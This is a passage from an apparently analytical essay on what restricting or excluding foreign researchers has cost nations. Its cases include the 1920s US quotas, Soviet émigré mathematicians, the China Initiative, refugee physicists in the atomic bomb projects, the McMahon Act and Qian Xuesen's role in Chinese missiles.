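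This estimate is less settled than the number of missing scientists, which is fairly clear. *Immigration, Science and Invention* (Moser and San, 2019), a draft of the same research, put the fall in invention at 68 per cent, more than twice the later figure, although its count of missing scientists was almost the same (1,170, against 1,164 later). The draft defined the affected fields by what immigrant scientists in the United States were working on in 1921, while the newer version uses publications worldwide. The estimated loss to everyone else therefore depends heavily on how economists define a field.

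The quotas also kept out low-skilled workers. Doran and Yoon (2020), in *Immigration and Invention*, found that inventors applied for fewer patents in cities and industries that received fewer low-skilled immigrants. If some of the affected research fields served those industries, part of the apparent effect of losing scientists is due to the loss of factory workers. Arkolakis, Lee and Peters (2026), in *Immigration, Innovation, and the Geography of Growth*, estimate that American income per head would have been 1.7 per cent higher by 2000 without the restrictions of the 1920s. That is a modest difference after three-quarters of a century, and it reflects the restrictions on all immigrants, not just scientists.

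### The mathematicians who arrived after 1991

The best evidence that a country can replace the researchers it shuts out comes from the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States. Soviet authorities had long isolated their mathematicians, opening their letters and requiring permission to publish abroad, and the two countries came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper in that field, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics.

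When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran used this emigration in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* to compare American mathematicians whose fields overlapped with Soviet ones to those whose fields did not.

The Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, against 7 for the Americans already there. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems. But Americans in the overlapping fields did worse after the Soviets arrived. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose interests matched the Soviets' completely published about 2.2 fewer papers over the period than one whose interests were unrelated.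 Americans in the overlapping fields also became less likely to write a very highly cited paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing.

Borjas and Doran then calculated the total for 1992–99, using the Americans' earlier careers as a guide, and for 1992–2008, using a different method.

| Papers a year | 1992–99 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the Americans with no influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
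| Published by the Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by the Soviet émigrés | 371 | 433 |
| Published in total | 9,246 | 7,831 |

In the first period the Americans published about 600 fewer papers a year than their careers predicted, which is more than the émigrés added. This suggests that the United States would have published just as much if it had kept the émigrés out, so *m* was about 1. Over the longer period the shortfall was only about 150 papers a year, a third of what the émigrés contributed, and the margin of error includes both no displacement and complete displacement. Total citations rose a little, but not by enough to rule out chance. Borjas and Doran allow that American mathematics may have ended up with "slightly more interesting theorems", but they also point out that nobody can know what the displaced Americans, many of them young, would have proved.

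They attribute the result to the number of jobs, which barely grew. Mathematics departments that grant doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the leading departments shrank. A university that hired a Soviet mathematician usually did so instead of hiring an American. In 1991, 12 per cent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed.

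Much of the difference between the mathematicians and the chemists probably comes from how far each field could grow. Chemical invention could expand, and the émigrés drew new people into it, while mathematics had a nearly fixed number of professorships and candidates waiting for each one. A country can therefore replace excluded researchers fairly easily when posts are scarce and good candidates are plentiful. When there is money for more researchers than the country can find, each exclusion leaves a post unfilled. The quota results fit this explanation badly, however. Academic jobs were scarce in the 1930s too, and American-born scientists still did not fill the places of those who never came.

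### The China Initiative

Under the Justice Department's China Initiative, prosecutors charged individual scientists rather than barring people from research by nationality, while funding agencies investigated grant-holders' undisclosed foreign ties. Some prosecutions succeeded. Cook (2026), in *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy*, mentions Charles Lieber, a non-Chinese chemist convicted over secret payments from a Chinese talent programme. Others failed, including the case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

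The effect on other researchers came mostly through fear, funding and choice of topic. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 matched scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups looked alike before 2019, but afterwards those who had worked with colleagues in China received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the others.

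That is a large personal loss, but the national loss is probably much smaller. Agencies do not return grant money to the Treasury because one applicant does badly. If the money went to other scientists, the country lost only the difference between the work it would have funded and the work it did fund. Some of the money may have gone to the comparison group, which would widen the measured gap. This looks more like the mathematicians' case, except that the amount of grant money was fixed rather than the number of faculty positions.

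Some scientists responded to the loss by changing topics. Chen moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics, and Li and colleagues found that former collaborators with China changed topics more than the comparison group did, judging by the journals they cited. Those who switched kept pace with the comparison group in federal funding, while those who stayed with their old topics fell behind. But the papers scientists wrote after switching tended to attract fewer citations. Switching gave no measurable protection to scientists of Asian descent or to younger scientists. It also didn't help in the fields that scientists were leaving fastest, including nanotechnology, particle physics and digital hardware, where those who switched lost even more.

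Li and colleagues count a scientist as inactive after three years without a paper. By that measure, 92 per cent of the scientists with Chinese collaborators were still active at the end of 2021, compared with 95 per cent of the others. Among those with Chinese collaborators, people of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the whole group and 64 per cent of those who stopped publishing. The measure does not distinguish scientists who joined a company and stopped publishing from those who gave up research, and a scientist who moved to Beijing and kept publishing could still count as active.

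These figures cover the whole deterioration in relations after 2018, which overlapped with the pandemic, so they can't separate the effects of the prosecutions from those of actions by funding agencies or the scientists' own universities. For a lead in dual-use technology, the changes of topic may matter more than the three extra departures in every hundred. A semiconductor researcher who switches to fluid dynamics still counts as a working American scientist but no longer contributes to semiconductor research.

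Simon expects some harms to appear more slowly, so they may not show in these data yet. He argues that replacing the foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who staff American laboratories would take large new investment, and he sees limited evidence that anyone is making it.

### Cutting off foreign science

Some estimates of the harm from isolation concern the loss of ideas instead of people. In *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (May 2026), Esposito projected large losses to American invention, including in AI, semiconductors and quantum science, if foreign knowledge stopped flowing in. He traced chains of citations from papers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research, to patents. About 360,000 NSF papers led to a patent, typically in three steps and eight years. Most chains began and ended in the United States, but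 foreign researchers wrote 56 per cent of the papers in between.

Esposito then randomly deleted a rising share of the citations that crossed the US border and recalculated each chain's shortest remaining route to a patent. Deleting half of these citations reduced the number of chains ending in an American patent by 11 per cent. Deleting all of them reduced it by 16 per cent overall and by 20 per cent in the technologies that Congress has designated as critical. For recent papers that had not yet led to a patent, he projected that complete isolation would cut the number eventually leading to an American one from about 61,400 to 39,100.

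His most striking figure is that complete isolation would halve the number of American patents for each intermediate paper that Americans write. Americans now write 55 per cent of the intermediate papers in chains that end in American patents. Under complete isolation they would have to write all of them, which alone would lower the ratio by about 45 per cent. The figure is a fair measure of how much work foreigners do for American inventors, but it assumes that nobody in the United States would find an easier way to make up for losing that work.

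The projection is also a better guide to how much would be lost than to who would lead. Under complete isolation, the number of chains ending in foreign patents falls by 64 per cent, four times the American fall, because foreigners can no longer use American science. But if half of cross-border citations disappear, the United States loses more than other countries, 11 per cent against 7, and if only a tenth disappear, it gains slightly while they lose. Since every chain begins with an American-funded paper, the model leaves out most of what other countries would invent from their own research.

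Restricting who may work on a technology would not cut citations in this way, because a barred researcher's papers remain available to anyone with a library subscription. But researchers also pass on knowledge that is not in their papers, or at least get others to read the papers. Borjas and Doran found that Americans cited Soviet work from before 1990 about 40 per cent more after the Soviet Union fell, though translations of many Soviet journals had been available for decades. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt, which Soviet rockets had detected in 1959 and which Soviet reports already available in English had described. Part of the loss that Esposito simulates could therefore result from keeping people out, but nobody has measured how much.

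### Projects that take months

Nearly all of this evidence comes from counting papers or patents from open research over years or decades. Little secret work appears in either. Moser and colleagues chose chemistry for their study of émigrés partly because the refugee physicists, including those who helped build the atomic bomb, did work that was often classified and rarely patented.

Much of *k* also comes too slowly to affect a single project. The émigré chemists' influence on American invention peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s, some 20 years after they arrived. Weaker appointments and badly supervised students take about as long to have an effect. A project that must deliver in three years will end before most of these effects appear, which leaves *e* × (1 − *m*), the excluded people's own work minus whatever others make up.

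On a short project, *m* depends on who is available now. American mathematics had a queue of candidates for every post, but a weapons or cryptography project may need something that only a handful of people know how to do. Suppose five people in the country can do a certain calculation, and a rule excludes three of them. If the other two are busy, the project waits until one is free or someone new has learned the method, which could take months. Even if the three are only a thousandth of the staff, their absence may delay the whole project. Excluding three people whose work nobody is waiting for may cause no delay. The national averages in these studies don't show either effect.

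The dismissals and the quotas shut people out of a whole country, whereas many security rules bar them only from a project or a building. In that respect the historical estimates overstate the harm from a narrow rule, since a physicist barred from one laboratory can do useful work in another. But a rule can also affect people it exempts. Congress exempted students and professors from the quotas, and they stopped coming anyway. A state that expects to compete for decades will also need scientists for later projects, and more than half of those the quotas kept away would have arrived as students.

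## What restrictions on émigrés did to the atomic bomb projects

The atomic bomb projects were short and secret, and at times they depended on what two or three people knew how to calculate. Germany had driven many of these specialists abroad as refugees, and their new governments did not fully trust them. Officials in Britain and the United States kept some of them out of parts of the work. After the war, the United States also shut out the British scientists who had helped build its bomb.

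### Britain in 1940

Rudolf Peierls and his wife were enemy aliens, but a tribunal put them in a category that had almost no effect on their daily life, according to *1940–45*, a chapter of his published letters. After Britain naturalised him in February 1940, he could also take part in civil defence, but his research remained restricted through the first year of the war. The restrictions did not cover nuclear physics, because hardly anyone in government expected it to produce a weapon. British universities had studied whether uranium could produce an explosion in 1939, but according to Fakley's *The British Mission*, the first results were discouraging and the work shrank once war broke out, to free resources for more promising projects.

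When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to keep itself going. The critical mass is the smallest amount of uranium that can sustain it.

Peierls had worked out a formula for this threshold and wondered whether it was safe to publish. Otto Frisch told him that, according to a new paper by Niels Bohr and John Wheeler, ordinary uranium could not explode. Frisch later asked what would happen if someone had pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7 per cent of the natural metal. They did not know how readily neutrons split uranium-235, so they guessed a value and put it into the formula. The result was a few pounds rather than the tons they would have expected, as Peierls recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science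 & History's *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview* (1979).

Laboratories had so far separated uranium-235 and other rare isotopes only in thousandths of a gram or less. Making tons that way was impractical, but a few pounds seemed possible. Peierls remembered agreeing with Frisch that the weapon would be worth having even if the separation plant cost as much as a battleship. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, put the critical size at about a pound, which was too low. A government committee raised it to ten kilograms the next year, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. An existing aircraft could still carry a bomb of that size, so their conclusion held.

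Frisch and Peierls also explained why the British government should hurry. The underlying data were public, so Germany might already be building the weapon, and they thought the only effective reply would be to threaten to use a similar one. They asked for secrecy too, since a rumour might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines".

Frisch and Peierls had little access to political circles, which Lee attributes to their status as aliens. Mark Oliphant, their head of department in Birmingham, sent their memorandum to Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, who passed it to the physicist G. P. Thomson. Peierls said that the physicists who received it had just decided uranium was no use in wartime and were about to disband. By 10 April they were meeting as what became the MAUD Committee, which soon had research under way at four universities and a chemical company. Going through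 Oliphant and Tizard can't have delayed the work by more than a few weeks.

Officials then barred Peierls, as an alien, from the project he had started. He noted the irony in GBH's *Interview with Rudolf Peierls* (1986). The ban could not protect the secret, since he and Frisch had discovered it. It also did little harm, because it was brief and the two men went on to do much of the theory behind the committee's July 1941 report.

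The radar ban helped bring about the British discovery only because officials had misjudged which subject was sensitive. If they had judged correctly, they would have barred enemy aliens from uranium research and let them work on radar, and the committee might have disbanded in April 1940. Nobody knows what Frisch and Peierls could have contributed to radar.

### The Uranium Committee in Washington

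Refugees also started the American effort. Smyth's official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, explains that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed doing. A small group of foreign-born physicists around the Hungarian Leo Szilard pressed for government money and for an end to publishing results that might help Germany. They included the Italian Enrico Fermi and two more Hungarians, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller. In October 1939 President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein that Szilard had helped to draft, and set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the Bureau of Standards.

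The American project made little progress for months, for reasons unrelated to nationality. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) could not name a single American experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. The government was slow to pay the $6,000 it had promised, and Fermi, who saw no hurry, turned to studying cosmic rays.

The exclusions began that spring, when Briggs left Fermi and Szilard out of a meeting planned for April because the matter was secret, although the research was theirs. They got in after Alexander Sachs, the economist who had taken Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, lost his temper. On 15 June a technical group that included Fermi, Szilard and Wigner met to advise the committee, and Briggs opened by saying that the group would dissolve when the meeting ended. He said that if uranium came to nothing, Congress might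 investigate, and it would be awkward to have spent so much on the advice of anyone but "American citizens of long standing". Fermi and Szilard were not citizens, and Wigner had become one only recently.

Briggs was worried about embarrassment rather than spies, so dissolving the group would not have stopped any leaks even if everything had gone as he wished.

Szilard wrote that American work on uranium then stood still for six months. Smyth's explanation is that the government created the National Defense Research Committee that June and moved uranium work under it before anyone could act on the group's advice. The reorganised Uranium Committee had seven members, none of them recent immigrants. One, Gregory Breit, was born in the Russian Empire but came to America as a teenager. Columbia University's contract began on 1 November, four and a half months after the June meeting, and was worth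 $40,000. The group had recommended about $140,000.

Some of this delay would have happened whoever had advised the government. The excluded physicists also lost less than Szilard's account suggests. Breit went on consulting Wigner and Teller, and Columbia put Szilard on its payroll the day the contract began, even though Army Intelligence had advised in August against employing him or Fermi on secret work. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers 2002) reproduces the Army's report. Byers, a physicist who knew both men, has a low opinion of the agents responsible and notes that the report reflects nothing of what Einstein and Wigner told the FBI.

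The limits on what émigrés could learn did more damage. Harold Urey, a chemist at the same university as Fermi and Szilard, was working on ways to separate uranium-235 but had orders not to discuss with them how to make it in quantity. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, a paper prepared for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, Szilard (1944) complained that this ban had hidden the most important fact about the bomb. He and Fermi had made the measurements that would have shown a small bomb was possible, and Urey knew about separation, but they could not combine what they knew. Washington learned that a small bomb was possible from the British in the middle of 1941, after Frisch and Peierls, who were in the same department, had worked it out by talking to each other.

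This is the most serious charge against the American restrictions, but it is only partly fair. Lee records that a British mission under Tizard shared the MAUD Committee's findings with American scientists as early as autumn 1940. The committee's later papers went to Briggs, and when Oliphant visited Washington in 1941 he found that Briggs had put them in his safe without showing them to his own committee. American officials had the findings and did nothing with them for months. Fermi might not have pressed them to act, since Oliphant found that he cared about building a reactor and had no interest in bombs. Szilard almost certainly would have, as he had already gone over officials' heads to the president once.

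By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. Oliphant toured the country urging American scientists to concentrate on the bomb. Szilard later said that if Congress knew the true history, it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one. In December, 21 months after the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, the government decided on a much larger programme. Shutting out Fermi and Szilard probably accounts for a few of those months, and official indifference for most of the rest.

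### Fermi and Szilard in wartime

Officials had already begun to ease the restrictions. In the summer of 1941 Fermi became chairman of the Uranium Committee's theoretical subsection, and Szilard joined that subsection and the one on power production. In December Italy and the United States went to war, which made Fermi an enemy alien. He received his clearance anyway and led the team in Chicago that produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The project would have lost him if Columbia had followed the Army's advice in 1940.

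In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, the Army's bomb programme, drafted a letter calling Szilard an "enemy alien" and suggesting that the government intern him for the rest of the war. He held it back only because of a hasty telegram from Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. In June 1943 security officers recommended ending their surveillance of Szilard, which had found nothing. Groves refused, reasoning that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on something vital. By that reasoning, surveillance could never have shown that Szilard was innocent. The Army never cleared him for Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed.

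Groves took an instant dislike to Szilard, who had argued loudly against dividing up information and thought scientists should run the project. His suspicion of Szilard wasn't simply about nationality, since two other Hungarians also worked on the bomb, Teller at Los Alamos and Wigner in Chicago, where he designed reactors.

It is hard to say how much harm the restrictions did. Szilard was, by his own account, useful in 1942. When attempts to make pure uranium metal with calcium were failing, he found a company willing to try magnesium, and the chemist Frank Spedding developed the method until his laboratory was making two tons of metal a day. Wigner had only one engineer to help him design a water-cooled reactor, which the chemical company du Pont then chose for the full-scale plant.

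Szilard also listed mistakes, such as the four months lost on an engineering contractor that the Chicago scientists thought could not do the job. He blamed the "exclusion principle", his term for the habit of giving authority to people who had no direct knowledge of the problem. Admitting every refugee to the project would not have ended this habit, which also affected Compton, who was born in Ohio. The government at first denied him control over his own supplies.

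### The British Mission and Los Alamos

Allies could also be treated as foreigners. In October 1941, when Britain was still ahead, Roosevelt suggested coordinating the work or even doing it jointly. Churchill took two months to send a cool reply, which Lee counts among his graver errors. By June 1942 Churchill wanted an equal partnership, but the Americans had overtaken Britain and Roosevelt was no longer interested.

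After the Army took over the American project, its security rules cut the exchange of information with Britain to little more than one method of separating uranium and the use of heavy water in reactors. When Peierls visited the United States in 1943, he told Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, that some of his statements seemed to contradict each other. Oppenheimer replied, in front of a witness, that he was not allowed to say everything he knew.

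Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. The British learned that the Americans expected to spend more than a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds that year. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British Mission, concluded that Britain should give up on building its own bomb during the war and help the Americans.

Los Alamos strictly controlled who could enter, but the mission's scientists could learn about most of the work once inside. Groves wanted to divide up information, as he did elsewhere in the project. According to Peierls, Oppenheimer persuaded him to let it circulate inside the laboratory in exchange for the remote site and restrictions on travel. Every week the scientific staff met in the local cinema, under tight security, to hear about one part of the work. Only a few subjects were off limits,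 such as the bomb's outer shape and the aircraft that would carry it. Fakley records one further limit on the British, none of whom joined the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

Nineteen members of the mission worked at Los Alamos, and six of them headed joint groups. By Lee's account, four of those six, Frisch, Peierls, Egon Bretscher and George Placzek, had come to Britain as refugees. Frisch's group was the first to demonstrate the critical mass of uranium-235. He also ran an experiment that helped determine the exact amount the bomb needed. This let the Army use the uranium bomb without a test explosion.

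Peierls took over a group studying implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core until it becomes critical. Teller had headed the group but, as Peierls remembered it, did little work on implosion. The group also included the spy Klaus Fuchs.

Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, called the British mission "absolutely essential" to its work and thought the final weapon might have been considerably less efficient without it, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *British Mission*. Groves always added that the United States would have built the bomb anyway. Neither man was neutral, since Bethe was himself a refugee from Germany and an old friend of Peierls, and Groves wanted history to remember the bomb as an American military achievement. Groves thanked the mission for its "great contributions" in August 1945, but by 1963 he called it only "helpful". Lee thinks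 the Americans would have beaten Germany to the bomb without the mission but might not have had one ready by August 1945.

Groves's claim also covers only the British Mission. It would be much harder to argue that the project could have managed without Fermi, Bethe, Wigner and Teller as well.

The year-long break in cooperation probably hurt the American project too. Without it, Peierls might have joined Los Alamos soon after it opened in 1943, instead of in June 1944. He might then have given implosion, the hardest part of designing the plutonium bomb, the attention that Teller did not give it. Earlier help could have saved weeks or months, though nobody has shown how many.

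### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Nazi Germany still had leading nuclear scientists after driving out its Jewish physicists, a loss often given as the reason it failed to get the bomb. Peierls and Bethe left after Hitler took power, and Frisch and his aunt Lise Meitner, both Austrian Jews, were the first to explain fission. Waldinger's figures show that the dismissals of 1933 also did lasting harm to German research. But Germany kept Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission with Fritz Strassmann, and Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics. Hahn's assistant Siegfried Flügge published an article on the explosive potential of nuclear energy in June 1939, and by the following spring a large part of a leading Berlin institute was working on uranium.

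Peierls thought the Germans knew enough physics to calculate the critical mass but may never have tried, because pure uranium-235 seemed so impractical. Yet he also knew that Heisenberg had said at a wartime meeting that the uranium in a bomb would be about the size of a football. Heisenberg said this in 1942, while briefing Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, so by then at least the Germans had some idea of how small a bomb could be.

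Germany lacked the will to pay for a bomb in 1942. The army had already given up control of the project because it did not expect a weapon in time for the war, and Speer then funded it only as modest research. Heisenberg said afterwards that a bomb would have taken an effort Germany could not make in wartime. This explanation was convenient for him because he had failed to build one, and the historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed Peierls, was sceptical of it. Peierls was more inclined to believe it. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, they first thought it was a bluff, and Peierls thought they were mainly ashamed of having been so sure that the Americans couldn't build a bomb either.

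Refugee physicists in America also helped to keep a serious German mistake hidden. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi measured the absorption of graphite, and the result was encouraging. Szilard asked him not to publish it. Fermi "really lost his temper", but he gave way after George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, agreed with Szilard. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because of impurities. The Germans relied on scarce heavy water instead and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. If Fermi's figure had appeared in an American journal, German physicists could have spotted the error.

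The historian Spencer Weart puts Szilard, a refugee whom the Army distrusted, at the centre of the first arguments over nuclear secrecy, and says that physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year later. Szilard had pressed hardest for this restriction on publishing, which probably did more to protect the Allied lead than any of the restrictions on refugees.

The expulsions could still have kept Germany from getting the bomb if they prevented an early start. The United States took about three and a half years from its decision in December 1941 to its first test. It spent two billion dollars, was not bombed, and had about 75,000 workers at a single site by 1945. A German programme that began in 1942 and moved just as fast would have finished after Germany surrendered in May 1945. To finish in time, it would have had to begin in 1940 or early 1941, when a question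 like Frisch's would have been most valuable in Berlin. Even then, somebody would have had to persuade a government that was winning the war to spend a fortune on a weapon it didn't seem to need.

So Germany might well have failed even if it had kept all its physicists. The help that émigrés gave its enemies is much more certain. Fear of a German bomb drove Szilard, Frisch and Peierls, who knew the Nazi regime from experience, to press two governments to act. In the earlier formula, the expulsions most clearly damaged Germany's position through *d*, the rival's gain from displaced people. The damage through *s*, the loss at home, is much harder to establish.

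### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders said they were willing to exchange basic scientific information with any country that would do the same. But in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which prevented the United States from sharing information about technical processes, such as how to produce fissile material, with any other country. British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to documents they had been using freely.

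Lee discusses a recent reassessment of the Act as less of a sudden break, since it put into law a reluctance American officials had shown since 1942. The Army had cut off the British once before, and Britain regained access mainly because Churchill appealed to Roosevelt. By 1946 Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office.

Just before the Act passed, Prime Minister Clement Attlee told the American ambassador that Britain would seek to build its own nuclear plants if it became law. In January 1947 his government formally decided to build a bomb. The Act was only one reason. In October 1946, after a phone call with his American counterpart, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin had announced that Britain must have the bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". British leaders also doubted that they could always rely on the United States to defend Europe against the Soviet Union. Some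 of them saw the exclusion as a blessing because it forced them to decide.

The British had learned a lot at Los Alamos, but their knowledge was fragmentary. They still had to learn to make fissile material and to produce components with unusual precision, and none of their people there had worked on plutonium's chemistry or metallurgy. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, almost six years after deciding to build one. The Soviet Union had tested its first in August 1949, with the help of its wartime spies.

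The McMahon Act therefore held back Britain, an ally, more visibly than it held back the Soviet Union. It probably delayed the British bomb by some years, but the United States gained little from that delay unless it saw a nuclear-armed Britain as a threat. The act could not take back information the Soviet Union already had, though it may have prevented later leaks.

Meanwhile, British scientists independently worked out the principles of both fission and hydrogen weapons. In August 1954 Congress allowed more cooperation with countries that had made significant advances of their own, and in 1958 a further amendment made a full agreement with Britain possible. Fakley, a British defence official, reports that when the two sides compared notes, they found that their weapons technology had developed in "remarkably similar" ways over the previous 11 years. Fakley had good reason to favour the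 British programme, but the Americans evidently also thought it worth sharing secrets with.

If the two programmes were that similar, both countries had spent years solving the same problems. The United States could bear this duplication far more easily than Britain, and there is no sign that it slowed the American programme much. It may have reduced Washington's influence instead. Under the Quebec Agreement, neither country could use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Once Britain had its own weapon, the Americans wanted as much control over its use as possible, and they had to offer cooperation in return.

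## Whether shut-out researchers build up other countries

After the McMahon Act, Britain built its bomb partly with scientists who had learned the work at Los Alamos. This kind of help is *d* in the formula, the rival's gain from displaced people. Stories about displaced scientists tend to overstate this gain because they attribute everything a country went on to do to one person. A fair estimate has to account for what the country would have done without them.

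### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

Qian Xuesen (then spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in America) came to the United States from Shanghai in 1935 to study aerodynamics. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the California rocket research centre, according to Linda Hall Library's *Hsue-Shen Tsien* (2023). He also advised the US Army Air Forces, which made him a temporary colonel and had him inspect German V-2 rockets and question their designer, Wernher von Braun.

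In 1950 the US government withdrew Qian's security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist, which ended his secret work for the United States. When he decided to go back to China, officials stopped him. They detained him for about two weeks and restricted his movements for five years, probably hoping that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955, during talks with Beijing, they let him leave for China, which gave a rival his expertise.

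*China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014) describes how quickly Beijing put Qian to work. In February 1956, four months after arriving, he sent the leadership a proposal on aviation and missiles. Premier Zhou Enlai decided in May that China would develop missiles, and in October Qian became director of the Fifth Academy, the new missile research institute. He won money and staff for the programme, trained its engineers and gave them theoretical formulas to work from. In 1962 he urged them to adopt a scheduling method that the US Navy had used for its Polaris missile.

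Lewis (2009) objected in *Qian Xuesen (1911-2009)* to a New York Times obituary that said Qian led China's space and rocket work "single-handedly". Lewis had just studied Chinese-language histories of the space programme with a colleague. Kulacki and Lewis (2009) conclude in *A Place for One's Mat* that Qian was not the principal designer of any Chinese rocket or satellite, and that dozens of other scientists, many of whom had also trained in the United States, made invaluable contributions.

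If the United States had restored Qian's clearance and he had stayed in California, China would still have wanted missiles. Mao had approved a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, nine months before Qian arrived, and the bombs would need something to carry them. China would also still have had Soviet help and other engineers from abroad. Erickson counts about 100 Western-trained people who returned at around the same time.

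In September 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to send China two R-1 missiles, close copies of the V-2, and five professors. The Chinese found the R-1 primitive and asked for something better. A second agreement brought 11 of the more advanced R-2 missiles and about 100 experts in 1957 and 1958. Erickson dates this agreement to October 1956, but he also writes that the R-1s arrived that December and that Qian went to Moscow six months later to ask for more. Kulacki and Lewis date it to October 1957, which fits that order of events. The first missile China built and launched, in November 1960, was a copy of the R-2.

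Qian's return probably brought forward Zhou's decision to start the missile programme. Without him, China might have waited another 17 months, until October 1957, when the Soviet Union promised large-scale help and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The delay would probably have been shorter, because the bomb programme would have led China to consider how to deliver the bomb anyway.

Qian mattered again after the Soviet experts left in August 1960 and Chinese engineers had to design their own missile. Their first, the DF-2, failed on launch in March 1962 because vibrations in flight overloaded a weak engine structure. Qian flew in to direct the investigation, and the missile flew successfully in June 1964. If the repair had taken a year longer without him, his return saved China between one and two and a half years in total. A much higher estimate would require assuming that nobody else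 among the hundred returnees could have run the Academy.

China's first nuclear-armed missile might not have been set back by the full length of that delay. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and did not fire a missile with a live nuclear warhead until October 1966. A DF-2 finished some months late might still have been ready before its warhead.

These estimates rest largely on Chinese histories, and Kulacki and Lewis warn that political authorities vet those histories. Official historians had reasons to flatter a national hero, so any bias probably gives Qian too much credit. Zhou also had reasons to exaggerate when he said that winning back Qian had alone made years of talks with the Americans worthwhile.

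Qian's influence didn't always speed up China's satellite work. In June 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous campaign for rapid industrialisation, Qian opened a meeting on satellites with a wildly optimistic speech. The Chinese Academy of Sciences soon resolved to launch one within 15 months, but the launch took until 1970. Qian and the German-trained meteorologist Zhao Jiuzhang separately proposed the effort that finally succeeded in January 1965. Zhao's proposal reached the leadership two days before Qian submitted his to the military's science committee. China would therefore have had a satellite plan without Qian, though Zhao might have struggled to persuade the officers who controlled the missiles.

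When the state would not pay, Qian could do very little. In 1970 he supported a plan to put an astronaut in orbit by the end of 1973, but there was no money for it. In 1977 and 1978 he wrote to a colleague asking for support for a crash programme to get someone into space by 1985. Deng Xiaoping cancelled what remained of the project in August 1978, and the first Chinese astronaut flew in 2003.

The Soviet withdrawal is arguably a better test of shutting China out than Qian's case. In October 1958, Moscow refused to let a Chinese delegation see its satellite design institute, and guides kept them three metres away from a sounding rocket, a small rocket for studying the upper atmosphere. Before the Soviet experts left in 1960, China told its technicians to learn everything they could from them. Seventeen days after the last experts left, China launched an R-2 missile using Chinese-made propellant.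 Its leaders put missiles ahead of everything else that year, even the atomic bomb. The failure in 1962 suggests that losing the Soviet experts delayed China, but by then it had the factories, designs and determination to carry on.

Even a gain of two years was small next to the American lead. The United States had intercontinental missiles in service by 1959, and China deployed its own, the DF-5, in 1981. Over the 25 years from Zhou's decision to that deployment, a two-year gain averages about 0.08 months of extra progress per month. That is a remarkable amount for one person, four times the 0.02 used for a whole displaced workforce in the earlier invented example. But few countries will ever expel someone like Qian, and he needed a government willing to spend heavily on missiles during a famine.

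### The space station China was already planning

The United States later tried to keep China out of its civil space programme. In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, or hosting official Chinese visitors, unless Congress specifically authorises it. Later versions allow an exception if the agency consults the FBI and certifies to Congress, at least 30 days ahead, that the activity does not risk transferring sensitive technology and involves no official responsible for human rights abuses.

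The Wolf Amendment permits a good deal of collaboration. Caltech's guidance, *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*, says that projects involving additional countries are generally permitted. In Secure World Foundation's 2021 panel discussion, *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment*, the moderator noted that the original text did not restrict individual Chinese nationals unless they officially represented their government.

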